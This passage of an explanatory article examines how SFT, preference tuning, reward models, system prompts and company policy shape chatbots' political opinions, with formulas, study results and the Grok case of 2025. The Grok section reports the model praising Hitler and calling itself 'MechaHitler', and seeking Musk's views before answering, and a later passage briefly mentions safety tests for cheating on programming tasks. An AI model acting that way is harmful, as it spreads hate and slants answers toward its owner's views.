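|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | -0.05 | -0.13 | -0.10 |
| Immigration | -0.10 | -0.12 | -0.17 |
| Climate change | -0.18 | -0.10 | -0.24 |

The neutral share fell in all nine cases. On immigration, SimPO also raised support by 0.18, slightly more than the 0.15 rise from Alpaca during SFT, which the researchers cite as evidence that SFT shapes a model's values. WildChat had a larger effect than any of these. But if a rise of 0.15 counts as a real shift, it is hard to call a fall of 0.24 minimal.

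The fall in the neutral share is also surprising, because it should have risen if raters' preferences made chatbots hedge. One possible reason is that the starting model, apparently the version of Llama trained on WildChat, had learned to refuse many political questions. UltraFeedback scores answers partly on helpfulness, which would count against refusals.

SFT also had the advantage of being applied first, while preference tuning only adjusted an existing assistant. Bhatia and colleagues did not apply preference tuning directly to a base model, so we can't tell from their results how far it would have moved opinions without SFT first.

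### When preferred answers take a side

Bhatia and colleagues built a preference dataset with strong political contrasts to test whether the data or the method limited the drift. They collected 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had a large Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then made two versions of the dataset, marking the supporting answer as preferred throughout one and the opposing answer as preferred throughout the other.

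The paper's appendix gives the results by topic. Averaged over all 11 topics, the share of answers with the preferred stance changed as follows.

| Model before preference tuning | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, trained on WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B, trained on WildChat | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on WildChat | Support | -0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
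| Qwen3 4B, trained on WildChat | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 3B, trained on Alpaca | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3 3B, trained on Alpaca | Oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

DPO can clearly change a model's opinions. The researchers say it moves a model only partway towards a stance that was rare after SFT. That fits the result on immigration, where using DPO to favour opposing answers raised Llama's share of them by 0.46 (the main text mislabels this figure as support). But on abortion the opposing share rose by 0.90, so the model went from opposing it in at most 10% of its answers to at least 90%.

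PPO hardly changed the opinions of models trained on WildChat, and the researchers conclude that it largely preserves the opinions set by SFT. They attribute this to PPO's penalty for departing from the starting model, and found larger drifts when they weakened the penalty. The Alpaca results don't fit this conclusion, because PPO raised opposition there by 0.36 on average and by 0.54 on economic and social policy, more than DPO did in both cases. PPO learns from answers that the model itself writes, so its effect may depend on what kinds of answers the model gives after SFT.

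The appendix lists identical drifts for Qwen3 4B and Llama in the Alpaca rows, presumably because of a copying error, so the figures could belong to either model.

Some of DPO's larger effect could come from its higher learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model. The researchers used the settings recommended for each method, and DPO's rate was 20 times as high as those for PPO and SimPO.

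Preference tuning can also produce moderation when it pushes opinions in the opposite direction from SFT. When DPO favoured opposition to climate action, Qwen's support fell by 0.37, but its opposition rose by only 0.08 and its neutral answers rose by 0.28. A developer looking only at the finished model might think that someone had trained it to be balanced.

In *Digital Pantheon* (2026), developers used DPO for the opposite purpose, to make Google's Gemma 3 27B speak for political parties in simulated coalition talks. They argue that SFT on party manifestos only adds a partisan style, and that the model returns to encyclopedic neutrality under pressure. They therefore added DPO with combative partisan answers as preferred and neutral or opposing answers as rejected, a contrast that the standard datasets lack.

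### Different results from the same stages

Olmo 3 is a useful check on these findings because its developers post-trained it in two ways. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models write out their reasoning first. Both go through SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning, but on different data.

The same stage can have quite different effects on the Think and Instruct models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured the variety of their answers on tasks such as story writing, summarisation and mathematics. The Think model lost most of its variety during SFT, while the Instruct model lost most of its variety during DPO.

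*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) found a similar split. In its test, a user writes that a coin flip will decide whether the chatbot does a harmless or a harmful task, and the text stops just before the result. A neutral predictor would give heads and tails the same probability. OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct did roughly this after pretraining and after SFT, but after DPO it strongly favoured whichever result led to the harmless task. No stage had this effect on the 32B Think model.

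Nguyen suggests that the preference data explains the difference. The Instruct pairs rank chat replies, while the Think pairs rank good reasoning above bad. The result is a counterexample to the idea that SFT sets a model's preferences and later stages don't change them. But the test measures what the model predicts the user will write, so the SFT version may already have preferred harmless tasks in its own replies.

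Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep and shallow biases in language models* that Olmo 3 7B's arbitrary choices became more biased at every stage of post-training. They asked the model to make each of 4,442 such choices 30 times, for example naming a random popular butterfly, and counted a choice as biased if the same answer came up at least 20 times. The share of biased choices was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after the final reinforcement learning. SFT therefore accounted for a little over half of the total increase.

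Most of the biases added in post-training depended on the wording. When Vo and colleagues put the same choice into everyday scenarios, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation, many of the favourite answers disappeared. The share of choices with a bias that survived this rewording rose only from 9.8% after pretraining to 12.6% at the end of post-training. If political opinions follow the same pattern, base models would already have most of the opinions that survive rewording, and post-training would mainly add ones that depend on how the question is asked. But the pattern may not hold for political questions such as immigration policy, which are very different from these everyday choices.

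### Political lean in reward models

The best reason to suspect that preference tuning causes a left-wing lean comes from the reward models used in RLHF. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-wing and one right-wing on the same topic. Three open reward models all scored the left-wing statements higher on average. The lean was strongest on subjects such as climate and energy, but on taxes the right-wing statements scored higher.

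The researchers also trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using three sizes of Pythia and four datasets of facts. They removed the few political examples they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model still scored left-wing statements higher than right-wing ones, and larger models usually leaned further left. For one dataset, a simple model based only on short sequences of words showed the same lean, which suggests that the lean came from the style of the examples, but style did not explain the results for the other three datasets.

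GPT-3.5 wrote all the test statements. If it wrote the left-wing ones more fluently or in a more typical chatbot style, a reward model could score them higher for reasons unrelated to politics.

Some of the lean could also come from pretraining, because developers build reward models from existing language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models based on Llama or Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based models tended to score words about freedom and achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, which tended to favour words about love and relationships. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way.

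When Christian and colleagues trained new reward models on identical preference data, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed, but it largely disappeared only after about 100,000 pairs. Even then, a gap remained between Qwen and the other two. Although these gaps are not in political values, they show that a reward model can pass on something from pretraining that its human raters never asked for.

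A later study did not clearly replicate the left-wing lean. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven reward models with Americans' answers to opinion polls. The scores best matched the answers of Southerners and people with less formal education, and were a weaker match for those of people with extreme ideologies. One of the seven, UltraRM, was among the models that Fulay and colleagues had found to lean left.

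The two results may not conflict, because Elle measured similarity to whole groups and did not test whether left-wing answers scored higher than right-wing ones. Its measure is also a version of the one Santurkar and colleagues used, so evenly spread answers could account for some of the apparent resemblance.

A reward model's political lean does not necessarily carry over to the chatbot. Fulay and colleagues scored isolated political statements and did not train any chatbots with their reward models. In practice, a reward model compares answers to the same request. If those answers take the same stance, its lean will make little difference.

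The UltraFeedback results of Bhatia and colleagues suggest that preference tuning may contribute to the left-wing lean. PPO raised support for abortion by 0.05, immigration by 0.11 and climate action by 0.20, and SimPO raised all three by more. These are left-wing positions in American politics, but a general tendency to agree would have produced the same changes, and DPO showed no consistent move to the left. Other stages are also plausible sources of the lean. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports a skew towards left-leaning content in all the pretraining and post-training datasets it examined.

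### Open recipes and large laboratories

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those behind popular chatbots. Bhatia and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and even their WildChat set is only about an eighth the size of Olmo 3's 2.15 million-example SFT data. But their recipe follows the usual order of stages, and Ziaei's results for the much larger Tülu 3 70B are similar in one respect. The spread of its answers fell sharply during SFT and then barely changed.

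The closest look at a large commercial model comes from Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), by Josh Engels and colleagues. They fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Google's own SFT data, skipped the later stages of training, and compared the resulting models with the released versions.

The two sets of models scored much the same on safety tests, which measured how often a model refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones, made the wrong decision in an ethical dilemma or cheated on a programming task. The researchers had not expected similar scores and warn that the result may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

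The experiment supports the view that SFT matters most, but it did not test political opinions. Its results also point to pretraining and SFT together, without showing how much each contributed. One reader of the post suggested that Google may be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety, in which case later stages could matter more at other companies.

The biggest unknown is what large companies put in their preference data. If it resembles UltraFeedback, preference tuning probably changes political stances only modestly. But a company could easily instruct its raters to prefer balanced answers to partisan ones. In the DPO experiment, training on fewer than 10,000 prompts was enough to make a mostly neutral model give answers firmly opposed to abortion. A similar number might make a partisan model neutral.

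## Why does preference tuning narrow the range of answers?

Preference tuning rewards a model for giving high-scoring answers, not for matching how often raters prefer each one. A slight preference among raters can therefore lead a chatbot to give the same kind of answer almost every time. It becomes partisan if raters slightly prefer one side's answers, and hedges if they slightly prefer neutral ones.

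Preference tuning can make a model far more one-sided than the raters it learned from, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no built-in tendency to amplify a majority view. If 55 of 100 example answers to the same question support a rent cap and 45 oppose it, the model that best predicts them supports the cap 55% of the time. SFT narrows a model's range of opinions when the example answers are narrow, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that it can also widen that range.

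### How a small preference becomes a large majority

RLHF trains a model to maximise:

average reward − (1/β) × divergence from the starting model

The starting model is usually the output of SFT. The divergence is the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the answers the new model gives. It is zero if training changes nothing, and it grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the starting model's. The penalty discourages this movement, and β sets how strongly.

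In this section, a larger β means a weaker anchor, as in the work of Dierking and colleagues. Other papers use β the opposite way. For example, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-tuning methods (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), multiplies the penalty by β, so a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point.

To see what this objective does, take two answers, A and B, and suppose that training has found the best possible trade-off. Moving a little probability from B to A then can't improve the total, which means that the reward minus the extra penalty must be the same for both:

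reward of A − (1/β) × ln(new A / starting A) = reward of B − (1/β) × ln(new B / starting B)

Rearranging gives:

new odds of A over B = starting odds × exp(β × reward gap)

The same holds for every pair of answers, so the full solution is:

new probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that no other solution exists. DPO is meant to reach the same solution.

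The exponential is what narrows the answers. Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds instead of adding to them.

The reward gap depends on the share of raters who prefer each answer. Developers usually train reward models on the assumption that the share who prefer A to B is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), so the gap equals ln(share for A / share for B). If 55% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

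### Partisanship and hedging from the same formula

In the first example, the starting model already matches the raters. It expresses view A 55% of the time and view B 45%, and raters prefer A in 55% of comparisons.

In the second example, 40% of the starting model's answers support a rent cap, 40% oppose it and 20% are neutral. Neutral answers receive 0.3 more reward than answers on either side. The table shows both models after training.

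| β | First example: view A | Second example: neutral | Second example: support and oppose, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 55% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 25% | 37% |
| 5 | 77% | 53% | 24% |
| 10 | 90% | 83% | 8% |
| 20 | 98.5% | 99% | 0.5% |

At β = 20 the first model is almost entirely partisan and the second almost entirely neutral, although the raters' preferences were weak in both cases.

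The second result can occur even if no rater likes neutral answers best. Suppose that half the raters support the cap and half oppose it. They always choose a neutral answer over one from the other side, but they choose an answer from their own side over a neutral one 85% of the time. A neutral answer then beats a supportive one in 57.5% of comparisons, with 50 points coming from the cap's opponents and 7.5 from its supporters. It beats an opposing answer equally often. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.30, so at β = 10 the chatbot gives neutral answers 83% of the time, even though every rater usually prefers an answer from their own side.

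These values of β are within the range that researchers use, but they mean little on their own because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Dierking and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 20 for DPO and from 5 to 1,000 for RLHF. The formula also applies to a model that has trained to the optimum and can set the probability of every answer freely. Developers often stop training earlier, which leaves the model somewhere between its starting point and the figures in the table.

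The reward gap for a 55% majority may also be larger than 0.20. Most preference datasets reduce several raters' votes to a single label, the majority's choice, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* by Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025). If A wins 55% of the votes on every pair, every label will favor A, and a reward model trained on those labels will learn a much larger gap than the votes justify.

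But if the preferred and rejected answers take the same stance, as they usually do in standard datasets, raters' choices create little or no reward gap between stances, so the formula predicts little change in opinions. A view could still become more common for reasons unrelated to politics, because rewards apply to whole answers. If the best-written answer happens to oppose the cap, tuning with a weak enough anchor will favour opposition.

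### Whether the reward or the anchor is to blame

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. If nothing anchors the model to its behavior before tuning, a 51% to 49% split among raters is enough to make it give the majority's answer every time.

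Xiao and colleagues also blame the anchor, because it passes on the starting model's preferences. In the first example, a β of 1 gives view A 60% instead of the raters' 55%. The extra five points come from the starting model, which already leaned towards A. The result would match the raters exactly only if the starting model had been evenly split.

They tested whether starting models are that lopsided in practice by having Llama 2 7B and the smaller OPT 1.3B write two answers to each prompt. The starting model usually made one answer far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. But the researchers suspect that length explains part of this, since a long text is less probable than a short one whatever its content. Two letters against rent caps, one long and one short, would show the same imbalance even though they express the same opinion.

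*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only resists it. The formula is compatible with both explanations. The starting odds carry over any lean the model already had, and the exponential adds the lean from the reward. The stronger the penalty, the more the inherited lean matters relative to the reward.

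*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) mainly argues that better optimisation would not widen the range of answers, because the narrow distribution is the correct solution to the problem that developers set. One of the paper's examples of a weak anchor corresponds to a β of 1,000. At that setting, even a 50.1% to 49.9% split among raters would multiply the odds of the majority view by about 55.

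GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that two answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio, however weak the anchor. If a model supports rent caps in 99% of its answers after SFT and opposes them in 1%, preference tuning will keep that split when raters like both views equally. It can restore the rare view only by rewarding it more than the common one.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that raters systematically favour familiar text, and they attribute much of the loss of variety in preference tuning to this bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes the finding this way: raters tend to choose the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias, because a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would reproduce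 it.

A slight preference for familiar answers can have a large effect. Suppose a starting model gives a familiar answer 80% of the time and an unfamiliar one 20% of the time, and raters choose the familiar one in 53.5% of comparisons. At β = 10, tuning raises the familiar answer's share to 94%. If raters are used to reading hedged prose on political subjects, this preference could favour hedging without anyone having a view about neutrality.

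At any finite β, every answer the starting model could give keeps a nonzero probability. But at β = 20, the first model would give view B only about once in 70 answers, and real chat models can be much more extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that on questions where every option should have been equally likely, more than 94% of answers named the same option. On some questions, the favourite was more than a million times as likely as another option. Doubling the randomness setting from its usual value of 1 would still leave it about 1,100 times as likely. The paper attributes this to post-training aimed at following instructions, but doesn't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of SFT.

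Zhang and colleagues recover some of the lost variety without any training by asking the model for a set of possible answers with a probability for each. According to The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique*, this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

### Losing the ability to take the other side

A chatbot with a one-sided default can still serve users who disagree with it if it follows instructions to take another view. Dierking and colleagues tested whether this ability survives one-sided training. They used everyday dilemmas, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. One is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which reflects how comfortable a person is with uncertainty. The dilemmas also cover five other value dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism and acceptance of hierarchy.

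The researchers trained 12 copies per model and method, one towards each end of each of the six dimensions. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. They trained on 1,417 questions and held back 1,536, including every question about work or family, to see whether the effects would spread to new topics.

They then asked each copy three kinds of question about the same dilemmas:

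- **Default:** which action it would choose, with no perspective specified.
- **Steering:** which action it would choose if told to follow a particular value, such as personal autonomy. The model had to follow both sides to pass.
- **Recognition:** which of the two actions expresses a particular value. Again, the model had to get both sides right.

After only a small part of the SFT run, the models chose the trained side by default on nearly all the held-back questions. They remained highly steerable at first, but became less so with more training, and with a larger β in both DPO and RLHF. When steering failed, they chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. The effects also appeared in the work and family questions, so the models had not merely memorised the right answers to particular dilemmas.

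In some of their RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues used divided preference data, in which 25% or 45% of the labels favoured the minority side. They report default collapse across the training setups they tested. This fits the prediction that a narrow majority is enough to cause collapse, although they varied the favoured side from question to question instead of having raters disagree about the same question.

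Steering might fail because the model refuses to argue for the other side or because it can no longer identify which answer that side would give. Refusals accounted for only a small share of the failures. Models' ability to recognise the two sides of a dilemma declined at about the same rate as their steerability, and steering rarely worked when a model failed to recognise the two sides.

The researchers then fine-tuned the fully trained Llama models only on recognition questions. The models' recognition and steerability scores had been near zero. After a small number of updates, both scores rose above 90% on questions held back from training, while the models' one-sided defaults mostly remained. So little training seems unlikely to have taught the models the values from scratch. More likely, the relevant knowledge was still in the models but had stopped affecting their answers. However,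 the recognition and steering prompts were worded similarly, so part of the recovery may come from training on that type of prompt.

Another problem is that the multiple-choice scores compare the probabilities of the letters A and B even when the model is unlikely to answer with either. Before fine-tuning, the model assigned 91% to 95% of its next-token probability to the two letters. This fell below 40% in most setups after RLHF, and close to zero for three of the trained models after SFT. Some apparent failures of recognition may therefore come from models that no longer answer with a letter. The free-text results, which don't have this problem, also show a loss of steerability, but it appears later in training. Some models that no longer chose the other side's option could still argue for it in their own words.

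The experiment used much more one-sided data than a normal chatbot's training does, as the researchers acknowledge, and they ran each configuration only once. It shows that strong training towards one view can damage a model's ability to express another, but not how much this happens in commercial chatbots.

### Training for a range of views

Recognition tuning helps users who ask for a particular view, but it doesn't widen the range of answers the model gives by default. Several other methods change what the model learns to maximise.

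Xiao and colleagues replace the anchor with a bonus for variety. The optimal model then gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(reward), which in the first example exactly matches the raters' 55% to 45% split. The simplest version failed badly on OPT 1.3B because almost all possible texts are nonsense, and a bonus for variety rewards nonsense too. The model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. On Llama 2 7B, the gap in perplexity was much smaller, 7.15 against 5.48.

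They therefore limited the bonus to text that is reasonably likely under the starting model. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this version brought Llama's preferences 29% closer to the reward model's and OPT's 41% closer, though both were still far from matching them.

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the anchor and adjust the rewards instead. They raise the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely produces, by just enough to make all the good answers equally likely. They report that this increased variety without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. But for political questions, someone would first have to decide which answers count as good. Making those answers equally likely would also overrepresent views that few people hold.

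Halpern and colleagues propose training several reward models and weighting them so that the weighted share scoring an answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the first example, reward models with 55% of the total weight would score A higher, and the rest would score B higher. A developer would train a separate chatbot on each reward model and choose among the chatbots at random according to those weights. Even if each chatbot always gave the answer its reward model scored higher, users as a group would still see A 55% of the time.

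On four datasets, combinations of two to four reward models matched the raters' votes better than any single model that simply picks a winner for each pair. The improvement tapered off at around six models. That comparison is fairly easy to win, because a single model that always picks a winner can't represent a 55% preference. Each additional reward model requires another round of training, and the developer would also have to run several chatbots. The researchers used the reward models to rank answers from an existing chatbot, rather than training the several chatbots, and found that the reward models had distinct preferences.

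#### Setting a target for each view

Stance-distribution matching, the method that Dierking and colleagues propose, lets the developer choose how often each view should appear. It adds a second penalty to the RLHF objective for departing from that target. With *η* controlling how loosely the penalty applies, the share of each view is proportional to:

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α, where α = β / (β + *η*)

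In the first example, ordinary RLHF at β = 10 produces view A 90% of the time. With a target of 55% and *η* = 1, the share falls to just under 60% and stays below 60% however large β becomes, so stronger training can no longer eliminate the other view. The target changes only how often each view appears, and training still favours the answers with the highest rewards within each view.

One language model identifies the prompts to which a target applies, and another places the answers on a seven-point scale. In what they call a preliminary evaluation, the researchers tested the method in two settings with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They rewarded one side of one value dimension and set a target for another. The model moved towards the rewarded side on the first dimension and closer to the target on the second. The training also reduced the probability that the models assigned to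 the answer letters in multiple-choice tests, from 97% to 82% in one setting and from 89% to 57% in the other.

The method compares the target with all the relevant answers together instead of with repeated answers to each question. Dierking and colleagues consider this more natural, since few users ask the same question many times. But a model could then meet an even target by always taking one side on rent and the other on immigration. It would resemble Cedar, the invented chatbot whose strong positions cancel out.

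#### Matching survey answers

Another option is to train a model directly on public opinion. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned the very small Llama 3.2 1B to reproduce the percentage of people who chose each answer in US opinion polls. On questions the model had not seen in training, the average distance between its distribution of answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. Adjusting the randomness of the model's answers by the same amount for every question reduced the distance only to 0.17.

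Training on one subject, such as religion or the environment, also improved the match on almost every other subject. Some of this improvement may come from correcting the model's habits with multiple-choice questions, since the same model's survey answers changed when Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the options.

Fine-tuning also lowered the model's scores on almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo reports from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in fields such as law and medicine. Jo also asked the fine-tuned model open questions, including what it thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and collected 100 answers to each. These did not noticeably differ from the original model's answers, so the training, which had changed the letters the model chose on a survey, apparently did not change what it said in conversation.

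A second version, trained on answers from the quiz show *Family Feud*, had different side effects. Its MMLU scores improved, but it cut off about a third of its short stories early and often told jokes without the punchline.

#### Putting several views in one answer

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, reward a model for covering several defensible views in a single answer. (The Overton window is the range of opinions a society considers acceptable at a given time.) They began with a dataset of everyday moral situations, each with at least five perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. After SFT on correctly formatted example answers, the model received a reward for each perspective it covered, a smaller one for keeping its perspectives distinct, and a bonus for formatting.

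Another model scored how well the answers conveyed the listed perspectives. Qwen3 8B averaged 27.3 out of 100 when the researchers asked it for several perspectives. After training, it averaged 47.2 without being asked, higher than the much larger GPT-5.4, which scored 39.2 when asked. On a separate test of social and political questions, training raised Qwen's score from 0.337 to 0.428, slightly below GPT-5.4's 0.441. The smaller gain suggests that part of the improvement on the first test came from learning what that test's lists of perspectives look like.

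The two main rewards can conflict. The table shows the results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, on situations with five listed perspectives.

| Weight on coverage compared with distinctness | Coverage score | Distinct perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 53.9 | 91.4% |
| 5 to 1 | 54.6 | 97.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 48.8 | 98.5% |
| 1 to 1 | 43.7 | 99.0% |

Without a reward for distinctness, the model's answers kept getting longer as it repeated itself to increase coverage. A small weight on distinctness stopped this without reducing coverage, but a larger one reduced coverage by up to 11 points and made the answers only slightly more distinct.

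This kind of training uses preference tuning's pressure toward one type of answer. As in the second example, the model learns to prefer answers that don't take a side, but now those answers must also explain what the sides are. A user who asks about rent caps once would see more of the debate, but someone who asks many times might get nearly the same summary of opinions each time. A scheme that labels answers as support, neutral or oppose would probably count almost all of them as neutral.

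## What do system prompts and company policies add?

A system prompt can immediately change a chatbot's answers to many political questions, without retraining. Company policies work more slowly because developers use them to decide which answers to reward in post-training. Anthropic rewards Claude for not taking sides on contested political questions, so at least some chatbots hedge because their developer wants them to.

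A system prompt influences a chatbot's answer by becoming part of the text that the answer has to fit. The opening of a landlord's letter has much the same effect on a base model, making it more likely to oppose a rent cap. PolitiFact quotes Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, as saying that one sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds.

A small change to the prompt can also make answers more moderate. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users saw a left-wing slant in several popular models. After such a change, many of the models gave more neutral answers, and more users trusted them.

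### Grok in 2025

xAI changed Grok's system prompt repeatedly in 2025, and began publishing the prompts after one of the changes went wrong in May.

| Date | Change to the instructions | What Grok then did |
|---|---|---|
| February | A block on certain claims about Elon Musk and Donald Trump | Withheld answers saying that the two men spread misinformation |
| May | A passage about "white genocide" in South Africa | Raised the subject in replies to unrelated posts, including a cat video |
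| Early July | Permission to be "politically incorrect" and an instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased | Said the left was linked to more political violence, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" |
| 11 July | An instruction not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media | Called the idea of many genders "subjective fluff", three days after endorsing it |

xAI blamed the first two changes on individuals. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports the company's claim that an employee made the February change without approval. xAI also said that the May change broke its internal policies, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. The July instructions were the company's own, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes the reaction to them.

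After the Hitler posts, xAI apologised and blamed the system prompt, not the underlying model. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI said an outdated instruction had led Grok to copy the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. That instruction may explain when the posts appeared, but the model also had to be capable of writing them. Tam's experiments suggest that post-training can leave partisan material in a model that sounds neutral by default. Permission to be politically incorrect was probably not enough to cause the posts by itself, since xAI restored it on 15 July.

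The New York Times tested how xAI's system prompts changed Grok's answers to 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Reporters queried Grok through its API, which lets programs use the model, and added the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times findings quoted by FlowingData (2025).

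heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the Hitler posts moved Grok's answers significantly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. Retraining a large model that often would be slow and expensive, whereas editing a prompt takes minutes.

The clearest evidence of the prompt's effect comes from a version of Grok without these instructions, which xAI sells to businesses. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT or Google's Gemini.

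### What the prompts don't explain

Some of Grok's behaviour had no basis in its instructions. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's new model, Grok 4, searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about abortion, immigration or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) points out that the model's prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. The computer scientist Simon Willison suggested that the model inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that it should share his views. Grok searched for Musk's position when asked whom "you" support, but consulted a range of sources when asked whom "one" should support.

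xAI said it was working on a fix to the underlying model. In the meantime it added a line to the prompt, reproduced by Willison (2025), telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A prompt can suppress a habit that a model acquired in training, but the habit may return wherever the prompt is missing.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* attributes Grok's move to the right mainly to fine-tuning. The New York Times results suggest that new prompts were enough to cause much of it, although the arrival of Grok 4 that month could also have contributed. Brookings tested the chatbots as ordinary users see them, so its results can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and prompts. They do show that the change was incomplete. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test since Rozado's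 earlier study, but a Pew Research Center quiz still classified it as an "establishment liberal".

Brookings also tested two chatbots from conservative social media companies. Arya, from Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question, but its answers to 42.5% of the questions were inconsistent across three attempts. Truth Search, from Truth Social, runs on the search engine Perplexity and cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative. It still scored left of centre on both quizzes, so restricting a chatbot's sources seems to do little to change its political leaning if the underlying model stays the same.

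More recent versions of Grok may lean right without xAI's prompt. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between US policy proposals and placed the models on a scale where Joe Biden scores -9.4 and Mitt Romney +9.5. Grok 4.3 scored +3.0, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored -5.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored -8.0. The researchers used their own system prompt, which specified only the answer format, so xAI's public instructions probably don't explain Grok's position. The distances are rough because another language model simulated the politicians' choices.

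### Neutrality as a training target

Anthropic has described how a written policy becomes part of training. Its staff write short descriptions of the character they want Claude to have, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit them. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several descriptions that the company has used since early 2024. In one, Claude answers so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. In another, Claude discusses different perspectives on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration without taking sides.

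Such a reward should make a chatbot hedge, as raters' slight preference for neutral answers can, but the developer chooses the reward. A model can also become neutral without such a policy. Bhatia and colleagues' small models did so by imitating GPT-3.5.

Under Anthropic's policy, Claude should do more than hedge. It should make the best case for most viewpoints on request and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. On rent caps, Claude could therefore state firmly what most economists expect, then give a neutral answer on whether Massachusetts should adopt them.

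To test this, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. The requests in each pair come from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

| Model | Tested with its system prompt? | Even-handedness score |
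|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

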